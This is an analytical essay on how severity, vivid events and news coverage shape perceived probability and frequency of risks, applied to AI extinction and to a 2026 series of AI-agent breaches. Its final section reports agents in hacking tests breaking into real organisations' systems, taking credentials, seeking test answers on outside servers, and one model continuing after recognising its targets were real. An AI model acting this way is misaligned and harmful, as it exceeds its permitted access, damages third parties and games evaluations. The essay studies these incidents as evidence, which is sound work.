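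AI extinction does not fall clearly on either side of this line. Governments and companies could do something about it, but an ordinary newspaper reader has very little control. If the explanation applies, we should expect inflated estimates mainly from people who think their estimate will affect what others do, such as researchers who advise governments. We should also expect some people to underestimate the risk. An executive has a reason to choose the lower end of the range if they expect a high estimate to bring costly regulation and a low one to bring at most criticism. Harris and colleagues tested neither group, so both predictions are extrapolations.

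Inflating an estimate out of caution causes trouble when someone else uses the number. Suppose a researcher believes the chance of a catastrophe is 2% but reports 5% to be safe. A minister then multiplies the 5% by the expected number of deaths to decide how much to spend on prevention. This counts the severity twice, once in the researcher's estimate and once in the minister's calculation, and makes the expected loss two and a half times too high. The researcher would do better to report 2% and argue separately for caution.

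Severity also affects the numbers people attach to expressions such as "unlikely". In *Communicating Environmental Risks*, Harris and Corner (2011) found that people took the same expression to mean a higher probability when the outcome was more severe. They varied the severity without changing how common the event was. Comparing two different events would have made the effect hard to test, because severe events are often rarer and people know it.

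The finding concerned environmental risks, but it bears on any public statement that uses words instead of numbers. If an expert says that extinction from AI is "unlikely", meaning 1%, listeners may infer a higher probability than if the expert had said the same about a minor data leak. The expert has made no mistake, and listeners may not realize that they have interpreted the word differently. Giving a number would prevent this, although listeners might then neglect the number.

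Sunstein accepts that in everyday cases it is often hard to tell whether people are overestimating a probability or ignoring it. He mentions a study in which people would pay more for flight insurance against terrorism than against all causes, which would include terrorism. He attributes this to vivid images that keep people from thinking about probability. But the word "terrorism" may also have made a fatal flight seem more likely, through the availability heuristic. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to ask participants how likely they think a fatal flight is, as well as how much they would pay.

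### Dread and unknown risk

Dangers with equally bad outcomes can frighten people to very different degrees. *Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) describes people's ratings of many hazards as varying along two main dimensions. Dread risk combines dread with a perceived lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. Unknown risk covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood or slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored high on both. The more dread a hazard inspired, the higher people rated its risk and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Experts' ratings followed expected yearly deaths more closely.

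An AI that escapes human control seems to match both descriptions closely, because it would be new, hard to observe, potentially fatal and by definition out of control. But Slovic did not include it among his hazards, and an expectation based on his categories is weaker evidence than actual ratings. Some AI risks would also fit the categories badly. For example, a biased hiring program can do serious damage without inspiring much dread.

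High ratings of dreaded hazards don't prove that people misjudge their probability, because participants were rating "risk", which to many people means more than the chance of death. Slovic argued that the public cares about features that experts' death counts leave out, such as whether people chose to be exposed, and that each side should respect the other's intelligence. Sunstein agreed that people may reasonably object to an unfair or involuntary risk, but he attributed much of the remaining disagreement between experts and the public to probability neglect. Someone who opposes AI development because a few companies are imposing a risk on everyone would still object, at least to some extent, if they lowered their estimate of the probability of harm.

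Feelings about a technology can also lower its apparent risk. *Risky therefore not beneficial* (Efendic, 2021) describes the affect heuristic, in which people judge risks and benefits partly by whether they feel good or bad about something. Learning about a technology's benefits can improve that feeling and so make the risks seem smaller, even without any information about the risks. By this account, an accurate news story about an AI system that helps to cure a disease could reassure readers about AI takeover without giving them any reason to think it less likely.

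### Headlines about existential risk

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common complaint that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in all, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five headlines with short lead texts about existential risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in content but not in how they were written.

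The experiments showed no consistent sign that existential headlines distracted people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, the headlines lowered people's ratings of the impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after a correction for the large number of tests. The third experiment, with 4,800 participants, showed a small, nonsignificant change in the other direction. Participants consistently rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, so reading about extinction evidently did not make them think it more probable than everyday problems.

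Existential headlines did raise one rating, that of AI's ability to cause existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third experiments. But the rating covered how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the harm, which combines probability with capability. Hoes and Gilardi recognized the problem and added separate questions about likelihood within ten years and about impact. For existential risks, however, they report the headlines' effect only on the combined question in their main article. The quarter-point increase therefore can't be read as an increase in the stated probability of extinction.

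Participants also rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate harms. This is probably because a ten-point scale leaves too little room for the difference between extinction and misinformation, or because people interpreted "significant" as significant for their own lives. Researchers need a better measure of severity to study how it affects probability judgments.

The sample came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid surveys, and was balanced by ideology and gender but not otherwise representative. Participants also saw only five headlines. The experiments don't show what effect months of coverage, or a warning from an Anthropic employee, would have.

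### Why extinction may leave people cold

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, were interested in how to mobilize the public for policies that reduce AI risks, rather than in how likely people think the risks are. They state this aim openly, and they tested messages on 1,063 people to see which themes would help. Risks to jobs and to children had the greatest potential, and existential risk came last in every demographic group.

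The weak response to messages about extinction makes it hard to apply the shock experiment directly to AI. If extinction caused the kind of fear that makes people ignore probability, those messages should have done well. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and have trouble relating to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The message test doesn't show which of these explanations is right. People might also have responded weakly because they thought extinction improbable, which would mean they had taken probability into account.

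The result is consistent with Sunstein's theory, because he thought strong reactions depend on whether people can picture the worst case. Most parents can easily imagine a child in trouble, but few people can picture eight billion deaths, so an extremely severe outcome can still produce little emotion. This is probably the main reason not to assume that findings about electric shocks apply to AI extinction, at least for audiences who find the idea abstract.

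The test measured what mobilizes people, so it doesn't show which harms are common. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be". That may be good campaign advice, but an audience that hears only such stories will have little basis for judging how often the harm occurs.

### The Harvard lecture

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, did ask for probabilities. They surveyed attendees anonymously before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for 13 minutes. About 180 people attended, and Kestin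 and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 of them.

The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the typical change, because 54 of the 89 attendees did not change their answer. Twenty-nine raised their estimate and six lowered it. The mean rose by about 6 percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

The median jumped because attendees chose from seven ranges instead of writing their own numbers. The middle answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoints, 50% and 70%, so someone who moved from 59% to 61% would count as having moved 20 points. Someone who thought the chance was 1 in a million had to choose the same range as someone who thought it was 4%, and both counted as 2.5%. The survey also labeled the ranges with words, such as "unlikely" for 5–20%. If people attach higher numbers to such words when the outcome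 is severe, as Harris and Corner found, an attendee who thought extinction "unlikely" could have had trouble choosing between the range that matched the word and the range that matched their number.

The question covered extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so people who expected humanity to survive without power could also give a high answer. Attendees also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded by outside intervention, and the question set no deadline. The 70% is therefore not an estimate of how likely extinction is.

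The audience was far from typical. People had chosen to attend an event about a book on AI killing everyone, and their median estimate was already 50% before Soares spoke. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, gave a median estimate of 5%. Only about half of the audience appears in the matched results, and those who stayed to complete the second survey may have been the ones who found the event most convincing.

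There was also no control group of comparable people who answered twice without attending. Some attendees may have changed their answer because they had thought about the question for an hour or felt they ought to agree with the speaker. Kestin and Soares mention this social pressure, which anonymity would have reduced but not removed. Sunstein cites studies in which people who discussed a low-probability risk became more concerned even when most of the discussion was reassuring. The counterarguments at Harvard therefore don't guarantee that the event had a balanced effect.

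Attendees with little previous knowledge changed most. Of the 15 in that group, nine gave a higher answer and none a lower one. None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down, which is too few to establish a trend. Newcomers would be expected to change their minds most whether they were hearing good arguments for the first time or bad arguments whose replies they didn't yet know. Confidence rose along with the estimates, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. They may be right, but people who have been wrongly persuaded also tend to feel more confident.

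The event can't show that severity raised anyone's estimate, because the audience heard arguments about why AI might destroy humanity as well as how bad this would be. To isolate severity, researchers would have to randomly assign people to two versions of the talk. Both would give the same reasons to expect that companies will lose control of an AI system, but the result would be extinction in one version and a week without the internet in the other. Each audience would then estimate the chance that companies will lose control.

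## How a vivid event raises the frequency people perceive

Someone who reads that an AI agent has broken into a company's network learns that this can happen, but not how many agents ran that week without breaking into anything, because nobody reports uneventful runs. If a friend asks her how often agents do this, she immediately remembers the break-in, and may take how easily it came to mind as a sign that break-ins are common.

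### From memory to an estimate

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) used the term "availability heuristic" for judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works, because people remember common things more easily than rare ones. But an event can also be easy to recall because it was dramatic or involved someone famous, and a person who relies only on ease of recall can't tell whether an event comes to mind for those reasons or because it is common.

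People can sense how easy it will be to recall things before they have recalled many of them. Tversky and Kahneman gave participants seven seconds to estimate how many members of a category, such as flowers or Russian novelists, they could name in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the correlation between these estimates and the number people actually produced was 0.93.

To show that people can misjudge frequency when they rely on how easily examples come to mind, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, K, L, N, R and V, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but words that begin with K are much easier to think of than words with K in third place. Of the 152 people, 105 chose first place for most of the letters, and the median estimate was that first place was twice as common. In another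 version of the study, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

Another experiment is closer to how people encounter events in the news. Participants listened to a list of 39 names, made up of 19 very famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 who then judged which sex had more names on the list, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names. Other participants tried to write down the names and remembered on average 12.3 of the 19 very famous ones but only 8.4 of the 20 others. Fame distorted people's judgment of the count even though they had heard the complete list, with each name read once.

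Many important events have no past cases to count. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge a unique event by trying to imagine how it could happen, and think it probable if one story is compelling. A film about an accidental nuclear war could therefore make such a war seem more likely without giving viewers any new information about missiles. They also thought that people dwell on extremely good or bad outcomes, which makes these outcomes easier to bring to mind. If so, severity can raise judged probability indirectly. Harris and colleagues' experiments on severity would not have detected this effect, because the experiments did not rely on memory. But Tversky and Kahneman offered these ideas as informed speculation and did not test them.

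They also described how a vivid case can make people overlook the cases in which nothing happened. A clinician who wonders whether a depressed patient will attempt suicide may think back over the suicidal patients she has known. Nearly all of them were depressed, so she concludes that this patient is in great danger. She has overlooked the many depressed patients who never attempted suicide, because they are harder to remember. People can make the same mistake about AI agents. Even if all five breaches that someone remembers involved agents with internet access, the chance that such an agent commits a breach could still be 5 in 10 million.

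### Ease of recall or number of examples

The experiment with names leaves it unclear what misled people. Famous names came to mind more easily, but participants also remembered more of them, so they could simply have compared the numbers they remembered. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1990), in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, separated the two explanations by making people recall many examples with difficulty. They asked 40 women at a German university to describe either 6 or 12 occasions on which they had behaved assertively, or unassertively, and then to rate their own assertiveness. Six examples were fairly easy to find and twelve were hard. The average ratings, on a ten-point scale, were:

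| | 6 examples | 12 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive behavior | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| Unassertive behavior | 5.2 | 6.2 |

Women who listed twice as many examples of their own assertiveness considered themselves less assertive. They apparently concluded that examples so hard to find couldn't be typical. The pattern narrowly missed statistical significance in this small group but reached it in a second experiment with 158 students.

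In a third experiment, participants listened to music while they recalled examples of their own behavior. Schwarz and colleagues told some of them that the music helped people recall the kind of occasion they were looking for, and told others that it helped with the opposite kind. When participants could attribute the ease or difficulty of the task to the music, those who listed 12 assertive examples rated themselves as more assertive than those who listed 6. This suggests that people stop relying on how easily examples come to mind once they have another explanation for that ease. Telling people that an AI incident is easy to remember because newspapers covered it for weeks might have the same effect, though nobody in these experiments was judging a public danger.

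The findings about ease of recall are also less secure than their fame suggests. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) describes a project that repeated 12 experiments with a large, nationally representative sample. All but the assertiveness study replicated. That failure casts doubt on the idea that people consult a *feeling* of ease, but much less doubt on the experiment with famous names. Listeners in that experiment overestimated the number of names from the sex with the more famous names, even if they did so by counting the names they remembered.

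### Judged and actual deaths

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, looked for similar errors in people's knowledge of real dangers. They told one group of respondents that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year in the United States, and asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes. They also counted the deaths from each cause that a local daily newspaper reported in a year. The table shows six of the causes. The estimates are geometric means, which reduce the effect of a few extreme answers.

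| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Estimated deaths per year | Deaths reported in the newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 36 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 1 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 278 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 29 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 12 |

Respondents generally overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They also ranked some causes far too high or too low compared with others of similar frequency. Lightning killed slightly more people than tornadoes, but the estimate for tornadoes was more than five times as high. Respondents thought homicide was more common than suicide, but it was less common. Lichtenstein and colleagues attributed such errors partly to how memorable, easily imagined and often heard about some deaths are. Participants could not correct the errors even when the researchers told them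 to avoid these biases.

The homicide estimate in this study was less than half the true number, although people often cite the study as evidence that the public overestimates murder. The estimate was too high only compared with the estimates for other causes of about the same frequency. Anyone who says that the public overestimates attacks by AI agents should therefore specify whether the estimate is above the true rate or only high compared with estimates for other kinds of attack.

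Newspapers did not report deaths in proportion to their frequency. According to a passage in Seenthis' *Charting Death*, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic found in 1979 that there were about three times as many articles about homicide as about all diseases together, and that the homicide articles were more than twice as long. The same passage gives deaths from disease as almost 1,000 times those from homicide. The ratio is about 92 in the national figures that Lichtenstein and colleagues used, but even then homicide was heavily overrepresented.

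The mismatch between news coverage and causes of death has also lasted. FlowingData's *mortality in the news vs what we usually die from* (2025) describes how Our World in Data compared causes of death with coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Homicide and drug overdoses received more coverage than their share of deaths, while heart disease and cancer received less. Gardiner and Allan, in *How News Coverage Distorts America’s Leading Causes of Death*, report on a newer study in which homicide and terrorism overshadowed chronic diseases, which account for 70% of American deaths. Editors have a good reason to favor unusual events, since readers want to know about them, but this makes the number of stories a very poor measure of frequency.

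### What people count when they judge a risk

It is tempting to conclude that distorted coverage produces distorted beliefs. The evidence for that step is much weaker than most accounts of the subject imply. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, pointed out that researchers had mostly used availability to explain errors afterwards, without testing what it predicts. They asked students in Berlin which of two causes of death killed more Germans, or which of two diseases had more new cases, and compared the answers with the predictions of four possible methods:

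- People remember cases among their own family, friends and acquaintances, and choose the risk with more of them.
- People choose the risk whose name they process more easily. The researchers measured this by how often the German press mentioned it, and in a later study by how quickly each student recognized it.
- People keep rough track of how often things happen, but their estimates drift toward the middle of the range.
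- People know only the average for a whole category, such as diseases or natural hazards.

In 14 comparisons of how well the methods fitted the students' answers, cases from a person's own circle and roughly tracked frequencies each fitted best in five and tied for best in one. Ease of processing fitted best in three, and category averages in none. The students therefore seemed to use availability in the sense of counting remembered cases, but press coverage mostly predicted their answers poorly.

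Recalling cases was also a better guide to frequency than its reputation suggests. The number of deaths that people could recall in their own circle rose with the actual number of deaths from each cause, with a rank correlation of 0.77. The correlation for press mentions was almost as high for causes of death, at 0.74, but much lower for infectious diseases, at 0.23 compared with 0.43 for recalled cases. People notice almost every death in their own circle, whether from a heart attack or a plane crash, while editors choose which deaths the press reports.

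Hertwig and colleagues also questioned whether the tendency to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones is a bias. Suppose people know the true frequencies but make random errors. If a researcher selects the causes that are truly the rarest, the estimates for them will tend to be too high, because estimates that contain random error are less extreme than the truth. If the researcher instead selects the causes with the lowest *estimates*, some will be included only because people guessed too low, so the true numbers will tend to be higher than the estimates. When Hertwig and colleagues grouped their data by estimate, the pattern reversed, and people seemed to underestimate rare risks. Random error explained a large part of what others had attributed to faulty thinking, though it did not account for every mistake.

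Random error can't easily explain why tornadoes seemed so much deadlier than lightning. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) tested whether that kind of difference is reliable. He classified 22 of the 41 original causes as dramatic and 17 as undramatic, then compared how each ranked in actual deaths, media coverage and people's estimates, using the original American data and two later studies from Germany and Switzerland. The media overrepresented dramatic causes in all three datasets. People reliably overestimated them only in the American data, and the three datasets together gave evidence that people's estimates were not distorted in this way. Pachur acknowledges that rankings can hide smaller errors, so he may have missed some. Still, his result seriously challenges the assumption that the public believes whatever the news emphasizes.

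AI incidents may be an exception. Pachur thinks people judged causes of death accurately because they relied on their own social networks and discounted what they had seen in the media. Almost everyone knows somebody who has had cancer or a stroke, but very few people know anybody whose computers an AI agent has attacked. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that people who can't recall a case among acquaintances may instead judge a risk by how familiar it feels. For AI agents, that familiarity comes mostly from the news. Readers may therefore be more easily misled about AI agents than about diabetes, though none of these researchers tested this.

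### What people do after a disaster

In a 2014 study of American flood insurance, Justin Gallagher found that more people held policies in the year after a flood, and that the number then fell steadily back to its earlier level. The number of policies also rose, though by less, in communities that had not flooded but were in the same television market. The long-run risk of flooding does not usually change so quickly, so memory and news coverage probably explain much of the pattern.

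Gallagher found the pattern consistent with people who learn sensibly from each flood but forget older ones or never knew about them, so it does not prove that people were irrational. A newcomer who buys insurance after her first flood may have misjudged the risk before that flood, and may misjudge it again ten years later when she cancels the policy.

A flood can also limit what people prepare for. Tversky and Kahneman quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found in 1962 that people on flood plains were "very much prisoners of their experience". They treated recent floods as the upper limit of the loss they needed to worry about. The same event could therefore make them expect more floods of that size and leave them unprepared for a larger one. Similarly, an AI incident in which a company loses some data could lead the public to expect more breaches without raising its estimate of the chance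 of a catastrophe.

The best-known example of harm from such a reaction comes from American travel after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Gerd Gigerenzer argued in papers published in 2004 and 2006 that many people drove instead of flying and died in road accidents as a result. The argument is plausible because driving is more dangerous than flying over the same distance. The number of extra deaths is much harder to establish, because the number of people who would have died on the roads without the attacks can't be observed and must be projected from earlier years.

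Other researchers have disputed how much of the increase came from people switching from planes to cars. Stress could also have made people drive worse, including those who had never considered flying. Avoiding a plane also doesn't show that someone misjudged the probability of another attack. Some travelers may have disliked the new security queues, and others may have thought hijacking unlikely but found the idea of it unbearable, which would be closer to probability neglect.

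### Rare events that people have not met

People can also give rare dangers too little weight when they learn about them from experience. In 2004, Hertwig and three colleagues reported that people tend to give a rare outcome too much weight when researchers describe a gamble and state the chances, but too little when they have to discover the chances by trying the gamble repeatedly.

Simple arithmetic explains part of the difference. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening on each trial, and each person observes 20 trials. About 82% of people will never see it, and if they go by experience alone, they will think it doesn't happen. The other 18% will see it at least once, so they will observe a frequency of at least 5%, five times the true value. The average across everyone is still 1%, but hardly anybody has an accurate estimate, because most people underestimate the danger until they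 see the event and then overestimate it.

Companies that use AI agents could be in this position. If 1,000 companies each give an agent 1,000 tasks, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious incident on each task, there will be about 100 incidents in total. Around 900 of the companies will have none and may reasonably report that their agents have been safe. A manager who checks only their own company's record will therefore usually be reassured.

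An increase in perceived frequency after an incident may correct an earlier underestimate. People who believed that agents never got out of their test environments were wrong, and news of the breaches disclosed from July 2026 onward brought them closer to the truth. Whether they then overestimated the frequency depends on the actual rate, which they can't work out from how much the news frightened them. A person who moves from "never" to "often" after one case has probably gone from underestimating the rate to overestimating it.

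### Repetition and availability cascades

People usually hear about an incident many times, from news outlets, commentators and politicians. Tversky and Kahneman cite experiments in which people judged an item in a list to be more frequent when its repetitions were spread out than when they were close together. An AI incident that returns to the news with each new disclosure and hearing may similarly feel like several incidents. Repetition can also affect belief. Hertwig and colleagues cite studies in which people thought a statement more likely to be true if they had encountered it before.

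In 1999, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein coined the term "availability cascade" for the process in which a belief spreads because it seems plausible, and seems more plausible because it has spread. People who hear about a danger talk about it, which makes it easier for others to recall, and those others then talk about it too. Kuran and Sunstein distinguished two reasons someone might join in.

Some people infer that a claim is true because others believe it. This is often sensible, especially if the others know more, but it misleads them when they mistake repetition for independent evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1% chance that AI agents frequently attack outside systems, and that a report of an attack is twice as likely to appear if they do as if they don't. One report should raise her estimate to about 2%. Ten independent reports of that strength should raise it to about 91%.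 If ten articles repeat the same report, her estimate should stay at about 2%. Coxon's resignation post was one person's account, however many people shared it.

Some people privately doubt a danger but fear the consequences of saying so. An official who thinks a danger is exaggerated may still support a ban because voters would punish her for appearing careless. Her public support then misleads people who judge the danger by what officials say, so fear of criticism and reliance on others' judgment can reinforce each other.

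Mistaken inference and fear of dissenting call for different remedies. Someone who has counted ten copies of a report as ten reports may change her mind when she learns that they share a source. The official already has doubts, which the same information would only confirm. She needs a safe way to express them, such as a secret ballot or an anonymous survey. A large gap between people's public statements and their anonymous answers is a sign that they are afraid to dissent. A belief that people also hold in private is more likely to come from inference.

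Cascades can also make a danger seem smaller. Employees may keep quiet about a risk because their colleagues would think them hysterical, and outsiders may then take their silence as a sign that the risk is small. If Coxon is right that senior people at AI companies are more afraid than they admit to the press, reputational pressure inside the companies has discouraged alarm, at least in public.

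### Social amplification of risk

Kuran and Sunstein mainly explain how beliefs spread between people. In 1988, Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed a broader framework, the social amplification of risk, which also covers institutions and later consequences. Scientists, journalists, officials and campaign groups each select parts of the information about an event, add interpretations and pass the result on. This can make the risk seem larger or smaller. People's reactions then have further effects, such as lost sales, lawsuits and new regulation, which may reach companies unconnected to the original event.

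The 1970s debate over recombinant DNA fits this description. Scientists themselves raised concerns about experiments that combined genetic material from different organisms, and at first the public praised them for being responsible. The more frightening scenarios then got the most publicity, and in many discussions people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. Some people ended up attacking the scientists who had raised the concerns. AI researchers who publish alarming results from their own tests run a similar risk.

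The framework is more useful for tracing what happened than for deciding whether people overreacted. To say that society has amplified a risk, an analyst needs an independent estimate of the risk's original size. Such estimates exist for floods and car accidents, but people disagree about how large the risk of an AI catastrophe is. Someone who calls public concern about AI "amplified" without giving an estimate is assuming that the concern exceeds the risk. Whether a warning spreads through repetition also has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

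### Vivid stories about AI

Tabi Ward led an experiment testing whether vivid messages make people more concerned about AI. The researchers' post, *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, reports that 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one short story about a harm such as facial recognition bias, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one that followed an individual victim and one that used statistics to describe the scale of the harm. Participants rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading.

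All the stories increased concern, and those about an individual victim increased it more. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.016) but only 0.06 points, which would be small on any concern scale of ordinary length. Most of the increase evidently came from reading about an AI harm at all, whether or not the story focused on a single victim.

Participants rated the stories about individuals as more vivid. (A caption in the post reverses the vividness ratings, apparently by mistake.) In a statistical analysis, vividness accounted for about two-thirds of the 0.06-point difference, and the rest was too small to distinguish from zero. But the researchers varied the type of victim, not vividness itself, so something else about the individual stories, such as sympathy for the victim, could have increased both vividness and concern.

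The experiment measured participants' concern but not their estimates of how often the harms occur, so it isn't direct evidence that vivid stories raise perceived frequency. A reader can become more worried about deepfakes because she now understands what they do to a victim, without changing her estimate of how many victims there are. She would then see the harm as more severe, and that new view might be accurate.

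The researchers recommend vivid stories to people who want to increase concern, but add that such stories can raise it too much, as the television series *Chernobyl* may have done for nuclear power. The most compelling of their own stories was about the victim of a nerve agent that an AI system had designed. That story was hypothetical, while the others came from news reports.

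## What the AI agent breaches of 2026 show about frequency

Between July and September 2026, the public learned of several cases in which AI agents had got into real computer systems without permission while companies were testing the agents. The cases come easily to mind because they stayed in the news for weeks, but they are also real events that people are right to learn from. How much they reveal about the frequency of such breaches depends on how they came to light, whether they had separate causes, and how many test runs ended without a breach.

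### How the breaches became public

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on July 16 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability, and they had gone to Hugging Face's servers to look for the test answers. Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organizations.

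Meta confirmed a similar case after the news site The Information reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Google did the same after a report in the *Wall Street Journal*, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Irregular, a Tel Aviv contractor that checks AI models for security risks, built the environments used in several of the tests.

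| Models | Date of event | Date of disclosure | Setting | Harm done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | From July 11 | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI | OpenAI's own hacking test, with reduced safeguards | Agents ran code on dozens of servers and obtained credentials and limited private data |
| OpenAI (Medicare portal) | June 18 | September | OpenAI's own test, in which the agent researched public spending on medicine | Agent read non-public files; no evidence that it saw patient records |
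| OpenAI (contractor's test) | Not published | August 4 | Irregular's hacking test, with internet access by mistake | Agent broke into one real website |
| Anthropic, three cases | April to July | July 30 | Irregular's hacking tests, with internet access by mistake | Agents took credentials, reached a database of live records and ran malicious code on 15 systems |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | September 9 | Hacking test | Agent broke into an outside system; few details published |
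| Meta | Not published | August 5 | Irregular's hacking test, with internet access by mistake | Agent broke into one company's systems; accounts differ on damage |
| Google | May | September 18 | Irregular's hacking test, with internet access by mistake | Agent got into three companies' systems; Google says it stopped before doing further damage |

The breaches with known dates happened between January and July, but the public learned about all of them within about ten weeks. The Hugging Face breach became public first, although it was one of the last to happen. Anthropic's fourth case was the earliest, but Reuters didn't report it until September 9. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened. A reader who dated the breaches by their headlines would think that agents began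 breaking into systems in July and had done so about every ten days since.

The headlines came close together mainly because companies had started looking. Anthropic began its search in response to OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI found the Medicare breach on August 11, during a review it had started after the Hugging Face incident. In late July, Irregular told the other developers about its faulty test environment. One discovery led to several others, as it would have even if agents had become no more likely to break into anything.

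### Seven disclosures with fewer causes

On August 6, Paganini (2026), in *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing*, counted three AI developers with breaches in two weeks and concluded that this was "no longer a one-off incident". It had happened more than once, but the Anthropic and Meta cases both occurred in Irregular's test environments, so the three announcements did not amount to three independent failures. A week earlier, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had reported breaches, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler was more careful, advising clients in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that the two disclosures "do not establish an industry pattern" but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

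The number of breaches also depends on what people count. The table has seven rows, four developers and a total of 11 affected organizations, leaving out four other online services on which OpenAI's models used accounts during the Hugging Face breach. The 11 may include the same organization more than once. Irregular invented a company for one of its tests without noticing that the name matched a real website, and models from more than one developer attacked that site. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each describe a breach that involved a name match like this. If the victims of those three breaches and Meta's unnamed company are all the same organization, the total falls from 11 to 8.

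Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that the disclosures after July 30 concern one underlying issue and "are not materially separate incidents". Irregular has an obvious interest in a low count, and its claim doesn't cover everything in the table. Anthropic's three cases involved three different fictional scenarios, only one of which used the unlucky name. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that Irregular did not give the total number of incidents. Still, the breaches in Irregular's tests all involved an unintended internet connection. Irregular has fixed that fault, so a forecast based on those breaches can't assume it remains.

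The later cases still have some value as evidence, even though they share a cause. If only Claude had attacked the real website, people might have blamed something peculiar to Anthropic's training. Similar behavior in other developers' models makes that explanation less likely. Irregular says that most of the leading models could easily exploit the site.

The models also behaved differently once they had signs that their targets were real, which a count of breaches does not show. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7, the oldest of its three models, recognized that its targets were real and continued, while Mythos 5 reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) contrasts Gemini, which Google says stopped itself, with Claude, but leaves out the Claude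 model that also stopped.

### The missing denominator

A breach rate is the number of breaches divided by the number of occasions on which one could have happened. Anthropic reported reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and finding breaches in six, about 1 in 23,500. Four of the six affected the same organization, and counting those four as one incident leaves three incidents, about 1 in 47,000 runs.

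Anthropic later widened its search to 481 million transcripts, and the total rose from three incidents to four, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That is one incident per 120 million transcripts, a rate about 2,500 times lower than before. Claude obviously did not become that much safer over the summer. The wider search presumably included a vast number of tasks that gave the model little chance to break into anything, and counting such tasks lowers the rate without making the model any safer.

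The number of known breaches also depends on how thoroughly people search. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* explains that Anthropic's first scan, which covered transcripts the company believed involved internet access, missed the January case. Victims can't be relied on to detect what scans miss, because the two organizations Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the breaches. Hugging Face did notice, but it had suffered a much larger attack. Agents whose operators keep poor records, or have never checked them, may have committed other breaches that nobody knows about.

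Irregular also reports a rate, with breaches in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. This roughly suggests that breaches were rare even in tests that asked models to hack. The rate would be more useful if Irregular also gave the number of simulations and incidents. It would also help to know how many runs had an open internet connection, because a run in which a model could not have reached a real company shows very little about what it would do if it could.

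### Changes in reporting

Even with a good denominator, a rise in reported breaches could come from a change in what companies report. Suppose, for illustration, that agents commit two breaches a month throughout the year, but 5% become public before July and 60% do afterwards. Reports would rise twelvefold, from about one every ten months to more than one a month, although agents commit breaches as often as before.

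The companies also disagreed about which breaches to disclose. Anthropic announced breaches that nobody outside the company had noticed. Google told reporters it had seen no need to announce its own case because its safety checks had worked as intended. Both policies can be defended, but they make it misleading to rank developers by their number of known breaches. A company that searches carefully and publishes everything it finds will have more known breaches than one that does neither.

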